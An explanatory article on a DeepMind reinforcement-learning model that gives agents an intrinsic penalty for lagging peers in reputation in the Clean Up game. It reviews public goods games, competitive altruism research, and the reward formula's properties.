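# Competitive altruism as an intrinsic reward: aversion to a lower reputation than one's peers

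## Public goods, learning agents and intrinsic reward

Competitive altruism is the theory that people try to outdo one another in generosity because others prefer generous partners and grant them more status. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) at the AI company DeepMind turned this theory into a rule for artificial agents. They gave each agent in a simulated group an internal penalty for contributing less than its peers and a much smaller penalty for contributing more, then compared the agents with 120 human players of the same video game. Several of the same researchers later revised their interpretation of the model in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which also presents the original data.

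### The linear public goods game

A social dilemma is a situation in which each member of a group gains by contributing less, but all are better off if all contribute. Economists study such situations in the laboratory with the linear public goods game. Each of $n$ players receives $e$ tokens and decides, at the same moment as the others, how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by $M$ and splits it equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing. A player $i$ who put in $c_i$ tokens ends with

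$$u_i = e - c_i + \frac{M}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j$$

A player who puts one more token in the pot gives up 1 and gets back $M/n$. If $M$ is smaller than $n$, the player loses on every token, whatever the others do. The group as a whole gives up 1 and receives $M$, so it gains whenever $M$ is larger than 1. The game is therefore a dilemma only when $1 < M < n$. If $M$ were above $n$, a selfish player would give everything, and if $M$ were below 1, the group would do best to keep its tokens.

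Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used what have become the standard numbers: four players, 20 tokens each, and $M = 1.6$. Each token given returns 0.4 to the giver and 1.6 to the group as a whole, so the giver is down 0.6 and the group is up 0.6. If players either give all 20 tokens or keep them all, the payoffs are:

| Number who give everything | Each giver ends with | Each non-giver ends with | Group total |
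|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |

Each additional giver raises the total by 12, but a player who stops giving also always gains 12 (for example, from 32 to 44 or from 8 to 20). Game theorists therefore call keeping the tokens a dominant strategy, and they predict that nobody will give anything if everyone is rational and selfish.

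People eventually come fairly close to that prediction. Over ten rounds of Fehr and Gächter's basic game, contributions fell to very low levels, and in the last round between 53 and 75 percent of participants gave nothing. When participants could pay to reduce one another's earnings, average contributions stayed between 50 and 95 percent of the endowment. Unlike the DeepMind model, Fehr and Gächter's experiments were designed to keep participants from building reputations. Participants were anonymous, and even in groups that stayed together, no player could track another's contributions from one round to the next.

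### Learning agents in a shared world

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each time step, an agent receives an observation, such as the pixels showing the part of a game map around its character. It then chooses an action, such as a step forward, and receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in this work it is a neural network. Training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely. The designer attaches rewards to events in the world, and the agent has to discover which actions cause those events.

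An agent of this kind learns to maximise a discounted sum of future rewards:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which McKee and colleagues set at 0.99. A reward 100 steps away therefore counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one, and a reward 300 steps away for about 5 percent.

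Several agents acting in one world form a partially observable Markov game. The world's state includes where each player stands, which apples are ripe and how dirty the river is, and each player sees only part of it. All players act at once, and each receives its own reward. The next state depends on the current one, everyone's actions and chance. One round of the public goods game is the special case in which the state never changes. When the state can change, actions affect what everyone can earn later, and contributions happen at particular places and times.

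The learners in the DeepMind model are independent. Each has its own network and learns only from its own experience, so the other players are part of its environment. Those players are also learning, so their behaviour keeps changing, which makes learning harder.

Players in a Markov game have no single action called "cooperate", so a social dilemma needs a looser definition. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues sorted whole policies into cooperating and defecting ones and compared their average payoffs. In a social dilemma, universal cooperation must yield more than universal defection and more than cooperating alone among defectors. There must also be a temptation to defect, from either greed (defecting yields more than cooperating when the others cooperate) or fear (defecting yields more than cooperating when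 the others defect). The public goods game has both, since defecting yields 44 rather than 32 when the others cooperate, and 20 rather than 8 when they defect.

### Clean Up

Clean Up is a public goods problem in the form of a simple video game. Five players move around a 23-by-16 grid that contains an orchard and, some distance away, a river. They earn points only by collecting apples. Apples regrow after picking, but more slowly as pollution randomly builds up in the river, and not at all once it passes a threshold. Each player has a tool that removes pollution, but must leave the orchard and walk to the river to use it. A second tool fines another player, at some cost to the user.

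If $F$ is the polluted share of the river, the chance that an apple regrows on a given step is

$$p \cdot \frac{H_{\text{depletion}} - F}{H_{\text{depletion}} - H_{\text{abundance}}}$$

where $p$ is the chance when the river is clean enough, $H_{\text{abundance}}$ is the pollution level below which apples grow at that full rate, and $H_{\text{depletion}}$ is the level above which none grow. People and agents differ in reaction time, so Hughes and colleagues gave them different settings.

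| Setting | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 1,000 | 2,000 (about two minutes) |
| Chance of apple regrowth at the full rate | 0.03 | 0.067 |
| Chance of new pollution per step | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Apples grow at the full rate below | 0% polluted | 30% polluted |
| No apples grow above | 32% polluted | 60% polluted |
| Fine: cost to the sender / loss to the target | 1 / 50 | 4 / 40 |

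In the agents' version, any pollution slows apple regrowth, and 16 percent pollution halves the rate, whereas in the human version nearly a third of the river could fill up before regrowth slowed. The 2025 paper describes the scoring inconsistently, with one reward per apple in its main text and one point for every two apples in its methods section, but the incentives are the same either way.

Free riders collect more apples than cleaners because nobody can clean and eat at the same time, while anyone in the orchard can collect the apples that cleaning produces. Hughes and colleagues measured this difference in their human data, counting a player as a cleaner in an episode if he or she spent at least 76 steps cleaning, a natural break in the distribution. When all five players cleaned, each collected 372.2 apples on average. A lone free rider among four cleaners collected 465.5, about a quarter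 more. A lone cleaner among four free riders collected 150.0, and players in groups with no cleaners averaged 109.6. In a regression, each step of cleaning above the group's average was associated with 0.97 fewer apples relative to the others in the group, but each additional step in the group's average was associated with 3.69 more apples per player.

Clean Up differs from the public goods game in the last two apple counts. A lone cleaner does better than a member of a group in which nobody cleans, so players have greed, but not fear, as a reason not to clean. A selfish player with perfect foresight would clean if nobody else was going to. The conflict is therefore over who cleans, which makes the game closer to Chicken, where each player wants the other to swerve but would rather swerve than crash.

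These averages reflect what people chose to do, so habitual cleaners may differ from free riders in other ways, such as skill. The evidence from agents does not have that problem. In 2018 Hughes and colleagues assigned the roles by removing some agents' ability to clean and giving the rest a small group reward, and they too found a social dilemma. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) likewise reports that even exploited cooperators earn more than agents when everyone defects.

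### Why selfish learners seldom clean

Selfish learners mostly fail to produce even one cleaner, although one cleaner is better than none. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained five agents without any social motive, using PPO, a standard learning algorithm. The agents rarely cleaned. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), selfish agents did worse than agents trained with any of the other methods compared.

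One obstacle to cleaning is the incentive, since each agent learns to improve its own return, which is highest when others clean. The other is temporal credit assignment, the problem of working out which past action produced a present reward. Eating an apple gives an immediate reward, whereas cleaning only slightly raises the odds that apples will appear later, in another part of the map, where another agent may eat them. The effect of cleaning is also hard to separate from the effects of what the four other learners are doing. An agent that learns by trial and error can be expected to learn to stay in the orchard long before it learns to clean first and eat later. As more agents settle in the orchard, pollution passes the threshold and no apples are left to eat. A single agent that starts cleaning may not be enough to reverse this, because pollution keeps arriving while it works.

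Cooperation is harder still when agents learn simultaneously. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) describes mutual defection as a frequent result of independent learning unless somebody modifies the rewards or incentives. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, however, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got self-interested learners to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma without adding a social motive. Their agents played half their episodes against another learner and half against opponents with randomly drawn fixed strategies, and had to work out from play which kind they faced. Agents that trained only against each other, or that received a label identifying the opponent, fell into mutual defection. Selfish agents can therefore learn to cooperate, but this game has two players and two moves, which makes it much simpler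 than one in which five players have a river to clean.

Agents that can reason about the dilemma in words also struggle with it. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, tested eight large language models, each in a team of five copies, on a variant of Clean Up with hidden rules about which tools remove which waste. The models often improved as they discovered the rules, but fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning. In a team of different models, one cooperative agent could keep the river usable, but doing so reduced its own return.

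### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

A designer could avoid these problems by rewarding every agent with the group's total. The supplement to *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) objects that this assumes away the question of how altruism arises in individuals. Sharing the total also rewards agents for outcomes they did not affect, a problem that grows with the size of the group. The alternative is to leave the game's rewards unchanged and change what each agent is trained to maximize.

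Extrinsic reward is what the game pays out, which in Clean Up means apples, less any fines. Intrinsic reward is a further term that stands for a motive inside the agent. The agent learns from the sum:

$$r = r_e + r_i$$

The terms extrinsic and intrinsic motivation come from psychology. Extrinsic motivation means acting for a specific outcome, and intrinsic motivation means acting because the activity is enjoyable in itself. Singh, Barto and Chentanez brought the terms into machine learning in 2005 with *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They placed the source of reward inside the organism because an animal's reward signals come from processes in its own brain. In their experiment, a single agent explored a simulated playroom with a light switch, a bell and a toy monkey, and earned an intrinsic reward for events it had failed to predict. This reward had nothing to do with other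 people. It shrank as the agent's predictions improved, which led the agent to move on to other events.

Work on cooperation kept the idea of adding an intrinsic term to the reward, but no longer used the playroom. Hughes and colleagues (2025) describe intrinsic motivation in this field as "any interpretable term added to a reward function". The word "interpretable" matters because an intrinsic term is mathematically no different from a change in the game's own rewards. If an agent eats an apple worth 1 while its intrinsic term is −0.4, the learning algorithm receives 0.6, just as it would if the game taxed the apple by 0.4. The modeller calls the term intrinsic by choosing to read it as a motive. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, called the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic reward "murky and controversial".

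An added reward term can therefore make agents cooperate without revealing much about human motives. Several different terms produce cleaning in Clean Up, including a dislike of out-earning one's peers and a reward for influencing what others do, but the resulting groups differ. When Mohamed and colleagues rewarded agents for the average success of the others, the group harvested 1,530 apples, but the two poorest agents did 96 percent of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. Agents with a version of inequity aversion, which penalises differences in payoff, harvested about 12 percent fewer apples but split both the apples and the cleaning almost evenly. Modellers can compare agents with human players on who cleans and when, as well as on whether they cooperate.

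## Competitive altruism: competing to be seen as generous

Competitive altruism is one explanation for why somebody might volunteer for the river while others stay with the apples. A reputation for generosity can bring benefits that outweigh what the volunteer gives up. Gilbert Roberts introduced the term in 1998, in *Competitive altruism*, by analogy with reciprocal altruism, the biologist Robert Trivers's term for the exchange of favours. Barclay (2004), in *Trustworthiness and competitive altruism can also solve the "tragedy of the commons"*, described a subtle competition to be more altruistic than others, in which the winners are preferred as exchange partners. Hardy and Van Vugt (2006), in *Giving for Glory in Social Dilemmas*, focused on social status, arguing that giving raises the giver's status and that status brings benefits the giver couldn't otherwise get.

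Some biologists reserve "altruism" for acts that leave the actor worse off over a whole lifetime, so the word is imprecise for behaviour that eventually benefits the actor. *The benefits of being seen to help others* (Roberts, Raihani and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses "competitive helping" for cases where people escalate their giving, and "reputation-based partner choice" for the wider process.

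### One good deed, four explanations

Suppose Ana spends a Saturday mending Ben's roof while their neighbour Carla watches. Another neighbour, Dan, also helps people occasionally.

| Explanation | What Ana gets | When she would not bother |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reciprocity | Ben helps her later | Ben is about to move away |
| Indirect reciprocity | Carla later gives something up to help her | Nobody will see or hear of it |
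| Competitive altruism | Carla picks her over Dan as a business partner | Nobody is choosing, or Dan is too far ahead |
| Concern for Ben's welfare | Ben has a sound roof | The roof is already sound |

Indirect reciprocity and competitive altruism are easy to confuse because Ana profits through Carla in both, but under indirect reciprocity Carla has to make a sacrifice of her own. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (2016) describes an experiment in which Swiss students could pay 2 francs to give another student 4, after seeing how often that student had given to others. In the simplest model, each person has an image score that goes up by one for every act of help and down by one for every refusal. People do give more to those with good scores, but Roberts and colleagues explain that this scoring rule has a flaw. Anyone who refuses to help a miser loses a point,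 so it is safer to help everybody, and then misers do as well as anyone else.

Under competitive altruism, Carla gives nothing up by choosing Ana, because she wants a good business partner. *Why humans might help strangers* (2015) likewise argues that a place in a productive partnership can reward the helper without the chooser giving anything more. Competitive altruism can also explain gifts with no particular recipient, such as a cleaner river. A reciprocator cannot easily reserve the benefits of a public good for people who deserve them, but a chooser can still notice who provided it. Under indirect reciprocity, Ana has no reason to give more than she needs to keep a good name, whereas competition with Dan should push both of them to give more.

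Ana may also help Ben because she cares about his welfare. This explanation describes what Ana wants, while the others describe how helping could benefit the helper, so it may be true alongside any of them. For example, people may have evolved to care about others because caring attracted partners. But concern for others cannot explain all generosity. Roberts and colleagues cite public goods games in which the group has to reach a target and people contribute even when their money makes no difference to the outcome.

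### Partner choice and costly signalling

Generosity can bring an advantage through partner choice alone. Roberts and colleagues describe a two-stage process in which people first help others at a loss, then pair off for a joint activity that benefits both partners. The most helpful people choose one another, leaving the less helpful to pair with whoever remains. Helping is worthwhile if the helper gains more from the better partnership than they lost by helping. This can work even if generosity reveals nothing about the giver. For example, female baboons groom mothers in return for access to their infants, and low-ranking females have to groom for longer. A mother can accept the longest grooming simply because it is the best offer, whatever it indicates about the groomer's character.

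Costly signalling is the route by which a gift tells Carla something she could not otherwise see. Hardy and Van Vugt give the example of a person who earns £100, gives £50 to charity and still has £50 left. Someone who earns £40 cannot make that gift, so the gift is evidence of wealth. More generally, let $b$ be the value of being taken for a good partner, $c_H$ the cost of a gift to someone with a lot to offer, and $c_L$ its cost to someone with little. The gift separates the two kinds of people when

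$$c_H < b < c_L$$

If both costs were below $b$, everyone would give and Carla would learn nothing. If both were above $b$, nobody would give. A signal is therefore honest because people differ in what they lose or gain by sending it, and a high cost alone is not enough.

The textbook example of this kind of signal is the peacock's tail, which Hughes and colleagues also use to introduce the theory behind their agents. But the tail does not benefit anyone else, and signalling theory alone does not explain why people would signal by helping others rather than by wasting resources. Roberts suggested that altruistic acts make particularly effective signals because the receivers benefit from them anyway.

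A gift can also signal intentions. A swindler who plans to disappear after one deal gains less from being chosen by Carla than someone who plans to stay for years, so the same gift may be worthwhile only for the honest partner. Choosers seem to care more about intentions than wealth. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice* (Raihani and Barclay, 2016), people who chose between a rich but stingy partner and a poor but fair one tended to put fairness first, especially when wealth was liable to change. Clean Up gives every player the same tools, so cleaning reveals more about a player's willingness than about their means.

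### Why rank should matter

The reasoning that leads from partner choice to a motive like the one in the DeepMind model has five steps:

1. People can see, or hear from others, how much each person gives.
2. They compare potential partners and choose the more generous.
3. Winning a partner is worth more than the giving costs.
4. What matters is therefore how generous one is relative to others.
5. A motive to avoid ranking low would therefore be useful.

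People seem to give more when others can see what they give. Hardy and Van Vugt put 66 students into groups of three for a public goods game in which each received 100 pence and the experimenters doubled the pot. After one round, half the groups learned what each member had given. Average contributions in those groups then rose from 58.7 to 68.2 pence, while in the others they barely moved (56.6 to 57.2). People who gave more also received higher status ratings when contributions were public (a correlation of 0.60), but not when they were private (−0.13). The design does not isolate the wish to look good, because students whose gifts were visible also saw what the others had given, and some may just have followed their example.

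The same experiment offers evidence that people compare one another's contributions. Groups picked their highest contributor as leader 82 percent of the time when contributions were public and 36 percent of the time when they were private, which is about the rate expected by chance among three people. In a second experiment, 150 students drew money from a shared pot and then rated one another as partners for a later paid task. On a seven-point scale, the student who had taken the least in each group received an average rating of 5.77, the middle one 4.93 and the one who had taken the most 3.21.

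These choosers had good reason to want a generous partner, but that is not always the case. *Partner Choice does not Promote Altruism in a Joint Taking Game* reports a preregistered experiment with 221 participants in which observers could expect to profit from a selfish partner. The observers showed no preference between selfish and generous partners, and the players became neither more generous nor more selfish. Generosity can even have social costs, which *No good deed goes unpunished* (2021) reviews. The second step therefore holds for some partnerships but not others.

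It is harder to establish whether being chosen as a partner covers the cost of giving. In Hardy and Van Vugt's public goods game, the top contributors earned less than their groupmates (about 146 pence against 166), and nobody measured whether they later made up the difference. Barclay came closer to testing this with 120 people in groups of four. They played five rounds of a public goods game with 10 lab dollars a round, then a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the experimenter triples it and the recipient decides how much to return. Ten groups did not know in advance what the second game would be. Ten knew they would play it with all three groupmates. In the other ten, players knew they would each choose one groupmate to trust, so a single player could receive money from all three others.

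Generous players attracted more trust. The correlation between what people had contributed and what others sent them was 0.72 when they played with everyone and 0.53 when they picked one partner. Competition had a smaller effect. In the last round, contributions rose by an average of 1.28 dollars per group (32 cents per player, out of 10 dollars) where players would pick one partner, and fell by 3.20 dollars per group (80 cents per player) where they would play with everyone. Over the whole game, contributions did not differ significantly between the two sets of groups.

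Barclay's results on rank matter most for the reputation reward because they show a benefit from avoiding last place but no sign of a further benefit from coming first. When players picked a single partner, the lowest contributor received less than each of the other three, but the highest received no more than the second or the third. Barclay suspected that players were wary of people who might be giving in order to win trust and then abuse it, since the temptation to do so was greatest in that condition. With only ten groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate premium for first place. Hardy and Van Vugt's partner ratings did rise at every rank.

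People can apparently benefit from being chosen as partners because they make a good impression in conversation, without having shown generosity. In *Partner perceptions during brief online interactions shape partner selection and cooperation* (2025), participants talked online, selected partners and then decided how much money to send. They sent an average of 6.98 units to partners they had selected and 4.49 to others. They had chosen partners who seemed warm and competent in conversation, but the impression of warmth did not match what those partners reported about their own agreeableness or benevolence.

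### Does partner choice make people give more?

People might give more in public simply because they dislike disapproval, so an experiment on competitive altruism has to add partner choice while keeping the audience the same. Barclay and Willer (2007) did this in *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*, and *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun, 2024) summarises the design. Two adults could each donate between 0 and 10 dollars, and the experimenters doubled the donations and split the total equally between them. A third person then joined one of the two for another game. In the first condition, this newcomer did not know the donations and got a random partner. In the second, the newcomer knew the donations but still got a random partner. In the third, the newcomer knew the donations and chose a partner. Donations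 were higher in the third condition than in the other two. A later experiment with children found the same pattern at age eight but not at five.

Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022), in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, repeated the comparison online with 2,253 participants and did not find the effect. One participant, the dictator, divided 50 cents with a passive receiver, either equally or 45 to 5. A third party could then respond to an unfair division by spending up to 45 of their own 50 cents. Some third parties could spend it on helping the receiver and others on punishing the dictator. A bystander later played a trust game with one of two third parties. As in the earlier experiment, the bystander either didn't know what each had spent and got a random partner, knew but still got a random partner, or knew and chose.

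Third parties spent about 5 cents more when the bystander would know, and about 8 cents more when the bystander would also choose a partner. The extra 3 cents for partner choice was not statistically significant ($p = 0.19$), for helping or for punishing. The effect remains uncertain, because the estimate is in the predicted direction and more than half the size of the effect of observation. The bystanders did behave as the theory requires. When two helpers had spent different amounts, they chose the bigger spender 63 times out of 65. With punishers they did so only 36 times out of 56, and punishing was also a weaker guide than helping to who would return money in the trust game.

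Batistoni and colleagues attribute the difference from Barclay and Willer's 2007 result to what the winner received. In the 2007 experiment, the chosen person got a fresh endowment for the next game. In Batistoni and colleagues' experiment, the chosen person got only what the bystander decided to send, which might be nothing, and an honest partner would return part of it. Their averages suggest that the prize was still worth having. Bystanders sent about 18 cents, which tripled to 54, and recipients returned about a third of that. A typical winner therefore kept about 36 cents, more than twice the 16 cents that the average helper had spent. Participants could not know this beforehand, so uncertainty about the prize is a better explanation than its size. If that is right, people compete in generosity when they can count on a reward for winning, which partnerships outside the laboratory seldom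 guarantee.

Hughes and colleagues also cite *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* (Giardini, Vilone and colleagues, 2021) as evidence that competitive altruism explains behaviour in public goods games better than other models do, but its experiment does not test that claim. In sessions of 16, 160 students in Valencia played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of four, spent five minutes sending one another messages about who cooperated, and then did both again in new groups. Two randomly selected leaders then took turns picking teams of eight for one last round, with a multiplier of 3 instead of 1.5. In half the sessions, the experimenters paid only the team that contributed more in that round, and in the other half they paid both teams.

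Students contributed more when only the winning team would be paid, and their contributions did not drop towards the end. But leaders picked teams in every session, so the difference between the two treatments shows the effect of adding team rivalry to partner choice. No one could be left out, because the two leaders picked seven people each, which placed all 16 students on a team. Giardini and colleagues also did not fit rival models to the data. The results on gossip are more informative, because step one depends on people hearing the truth about one another. About 62 percent of the messages that began "I know that" were truthful. In the sessions with team rivalry, students who contributed more also sent a larger share of true messages.

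The chimpanzee experiment removed reputation almost entirely. Seven chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo played in groups of three. Two proposers each had eight grapes and pushed some towards a responder, who could accept only one offer. The winning proposer kept the rest of its grapes and the loser got nothing. In control sessions, only one proposer at a time made an offer. Competition did not make the chimpanzees more generous overall, as they offered about 31 percent of the grapes with a rival and 37 percent without. Within a session, however, the probability that a proposer's last offer exceeded its first was 0.57 with a rival and 0.37 without, although offers with a rival also started lower (2.3 grapes against 3.5).

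Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues acknowledge that this can be read as bargaining. The responder ate what the proposers offered and did not need to infer anything about their character. The experiment therefore supports the idea that competition for a partner can raise offers, but it provides little evidence about whether chimpanzees care how generous they appear.

### From an advantage to a motive

Even if ranking low in generosity harms people, they may not feel an aversion to it. Eating keeps animals alive, but they eat because they are hungry, not because they aim to survive. Similarly, mending the roof might lead Carla to choose Ana whether Ana does it because she dislikes being less generous than Dan, enjoys admiration, wants Carla's business, or cares about Ben.

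Competition does not require a concern for rank. The chimpanzees were more likely to raise an offer after a rejection (0.51) than after an acceptance (0.29), but they did not tend to match the rival offer that had just beaten them. Two animals that each follow the rule "offer more if the last offer failed" will bid each other up even if neither cares who is ahead. There was some sign that the chimpanzees did more than follow such a rule when one proposer could see the other's offer before making its own. In the later sessions, apes that had just lost outbid offers of up to four grapes more often than a habit of making small offers would predict.

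An aversion to having a lower reputation than one's peers spares a person from calculating who is watching, who will be choosing partners next year or what a partnership will be worth. In *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, Arai, Tooby and Cosmides (2022) found evidence that motives follow general expectations about such things. In a trust game with punishment, played by 519 people in the United States and 520 in Japan, participants who believed that people around them could easily find new partners reciprocated more and punished less. These beliefs mattered more than a cue within the experiment about switching partners, although participants noticed the cue. They seem to have brought to the experiment a disposition suited to their ordinary lives. However, the beliefs were not randomly assigned, and a disposition to return favours differs from a dislike of low rank.

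Sincere concern for others might attract partners better than an aversion to ranking low, because observers discount generosity that looks strategic. De Freitas, DeScioli and colleagues, in *Maimonides' Ladder*, found that people judged a gift more charitable when neither donor nor recipient knew who the other was than when the donor knew the recipient. Someone who visibly tries to give more than the neighbours may lose the credit for it. However, *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* (2025) presents a model in which the freedom to change partners weakens real concern. An individual who can easily replace a partner has less reason to protect the current one, so help becomes more common when others are watching and rarer when they are not. A motive tied to visible standing would suit those conditions better than sympathy.

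In another experiment, Hardy and Van Vugt told 57 students that they were playing in groups of four, though a computer controlled the other players, and randomly made some of them group leaders. Leaders contributed in 81 percent of rounds and ordinary members in 65 percent. This seems to conflict with an aversion to ranking low, which might be expected to make ordinary members give more. But the students' standing was assigned at random and didn't reflect past generosity, so they had no reputation deficit to repair.

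Hughes and colleagues assume that their agents prefer a higher reputation than others in their group, and they interpret the penalty for falling behind as an aversion to others being more generous. Players in Clean Up never choose partners, so the penalty has to stand in for whatever they would lose elsewhere by having a poor reputation. The model's reputation reward also penalises being ahead, although competitive altruism gives no comparable reason to dislike that.

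## The reputation reward, term by term

On every time step, an agent in the DeepMind model receives its extrinsic reward plus a reputation reward, which depends on how its recent cleaning compares with the group's. Hughes and colleagues define the reputation reward, $r_i$, in a way that amounts to

$$r_i = -\bigl[\alpha \max(0,\, \bar{c} - c_{\text{self}}) + \beta \max(0,\, c_{\text{self}} - \bar{c})\bigr]$$

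$c_{\text{self}}$ is the agent's own contribution level and $\bar{c}$ is the group average. Each $\max$ replaces a negative gap with zero, so at most one penalty applies at a time. An agent below the average loses $\alpha$ for each unit of shortfall, and an agent above it loses $\beta$ for each unit of excess.

The penalties vary slightly between agents to reflect differences between people. Each agent's falling-behind penalty $\alpha$ is drawn uniformly between 2.4 and 3.0, and its getting-ahead penalty $\beta$ between 0.16 and 0.20. The averages are 2.7 and 0.18, so a shortfall in reputation is penalized about 15 times as heavily as an excess of the same size. Even at the extremes the ratio stays between 12 and 19, so every agent is penalized more for falling behind than for getting ahead.

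The formula has the same form as the one in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, but it compares contributions instead of payoffs.

### A score with a short memory

The contribution level is a running score that starts each episode at zero:

$$c_t = 0.97\, c_{t-1} + q_t$$

The term $q_t$ is 1 if the agent contributed on step $t$ and 0 otherwise. Hughes and colleagues describe the contribution level as the amount of pollution cleaned, but the score counts steps, so an agent gets the same credit for removing a lot of pollution in one step as for removing a little. The agent gets no credit for fining free riders.

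An agent that cleans without pause approaches a maximum score of $1/(1-0.97)$, or about 33. It has a score of 10 after about 12 steps. If it then returns to the orchard, the score halves about every 23 steps:

$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.97} \approx 22.8$$

After 30 steps, the score of 10 has fallen to 4, roughly the score of an agent that has just started and cleaned for four steps. After 100 steps, a tenth of an episode, 5 percent of the original score is left.

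Reputation in this model is therefore close to a record of what an agent is doing now. The agent's network has a memory and could keep track of who cleaned earlier, but the reward depends only on the score. In the human version of the game, 2,000 steps took about two minutes, and players saw the same measure of recent contributions as coloured bars. If the bars used the same smoothing at every step, they halved about every 1.4 seconds once a player stopped cleaning. The bar of a player who cleaned for a minute and then ate apples for ten seconds would have almost disappeared. Competitive altruism usually concerns reputations that last long enough for people to use them in choosing partners.

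### Four assumptions

Hughes and colleagues list the assumptions behind the model:

1. Extrinsic and intrinsic reward together motivate behaviour.
2. The intrinsic reward mainly reflects a dislike of ranking below one's peers in reputation and, to a lesser degree, a dislike of peers who free ride on one's work.
3. Group members have common knowledge of which actions affect reputations, and in which direction.
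4. Human cooperation plays out over several timescales, and the motive for reputation can operate within minutes.

The first two restate the formula in psychological terms. The fourth allows a motive that people presumably acquired for long relationships to appear in a two-minute game, although past actions affect the score for much less than a minute.

The third assumption matters most. Common knowledge means that everyone knows which actions count, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. The designers built this knowledge in by giving each agent the scores as an input alongside its view of the map, and by making the penalty depend on the same scores. The agents have to learn how and when to clean, but they don't have to learn that cleaning is what earns a good reputation. If the designers had put apple-picking into $q_t$ instead, agents would be penalised for picking fewer apples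 than their neighbours.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation and suggest that agents might instead learn norms from how others punish violations. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, make a similar objection to reputation models in general. They argue that methods that fix in advance what a good reputation is may adapt badly to new settings and unfamiliar partners. Their agents, in populations of ten, play two-player games in random pairs. Each agent keeps a private rating of every other agent, shares its ratings with its neighbours in a network, and learns from the game's payoffs alone how to rate others and how to act on the ratings. Shared standards and cooperation emerged together, so a model of reputation does not always need the third assumption. But these games are much simpler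 than Clean Up. In one, a player only decides whether to give up some of its own payoff to give a partner a larger benefit.

### Five agents at one moment

Suppose five agents have contribution levels of 10, 4, 4, 1 and 1, and all have the weights $\alpha = 2.7$ and $\beta = 0.18$. The average contribution level is 4.

| Agent | Contribution level | Gap from the average | Reputation reward on this step |
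|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | +6 | −1.08 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | −3 | −8.1 |
| E | 1 | −3 | −8.1 |

Agent A has done the most but still receives a penalty. B and C do best because they are exactly at the average. D and E are half as far from the average as A, but each receives a penalty 7.5 times as large.

This term is never positive. Hughes and colleagues call the intrinsic reward "always negative", which is slightly too strong, since it is zero for an agent at the average. But their main point, that an agent can only earn positive reward by eating apples, still holds.

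The formula is also blind to how much the group does. The shortfalls below an average always add up to the same amount as the excesses above it (6 in the table), so if everyone has the same weights, the group's total reputation reward is

$$-(\alpha + \beta) \times (\text{total excess above the average})$$

In the table this is $-2.88 \times 6 = -17.28$. The total depends only on how unequal the contributions are, so five agents get zero whether they all clean constantly or all never clean.

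One agent's effort also lowers the reputation reward of others. If A's score rises from 10 to 11, the average rises by 0.2, A loses a further 0.144, and the other four lose 0.54 each. If D's score rises from 1 to 2 instead, D gains 2.16 and A gains 0.036, while B, C and E lose 0.54 each because the average rises. On this measure, the group as a whole gains when an agent catches up (here by 0.576) and loses when one pulls further ahead.

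These effects could get cleaning started at the beginning of a training episode. Hughes and colleagues began training episodes with a fully polluted river and an empty orchard, so there was nothing to eat until an agent cleaned. All scores and reputation rewards are zero at that point. Suppose agent A, acting more or less at random, cleans for one step. Its score becomes 1 and the average becomes 0.2. A loses 0.144 for being ahead, and each of the others loses 0.54 for being behind. On the next step, B loses another 0.52 if it does nothing but only 0.11 if it cleans. The penalty therefore gives B a reason to follow A, and B benefits immediately, long before any apples grow. But the penalty gives A no reason to go first, so the first contribution has to come from exploration or the prospect of apples.

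### Is this competition?

Under this formula, an agent loses reward when its reputation rises from the group average to the top. The formula therefore does not express the preference that Hughes and colleagues assume when they introduce the reward, which is that agents want a higher reputation than others in their group. To express that preference, the second penalty would have to be a bonus.

They place the competitive part in the falling-behind penalty, since competitive altruism makes it bad to have peers who are more generous than oneself. The getting-ahead penalty represents the grievance of doing more than one's share while others free ride. Elsewhere they write, more modestly, that the reward motivates agents to contribute at least as much as the group's mean. That description fits the formula best, because the agents want to avoid falling behind but have no wish to get ahead.

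This is still a recognisable form of competitive altruism. When players in Barclay's trust experiment picked a single partner, they placed less trust in whoever came last but no extra trust in whoever came first. A motive to keep up would therefore have served players about as well as a motive to lead. The reward fits less well with Roberts's theory, in which rivals keep trying to outdo each other.

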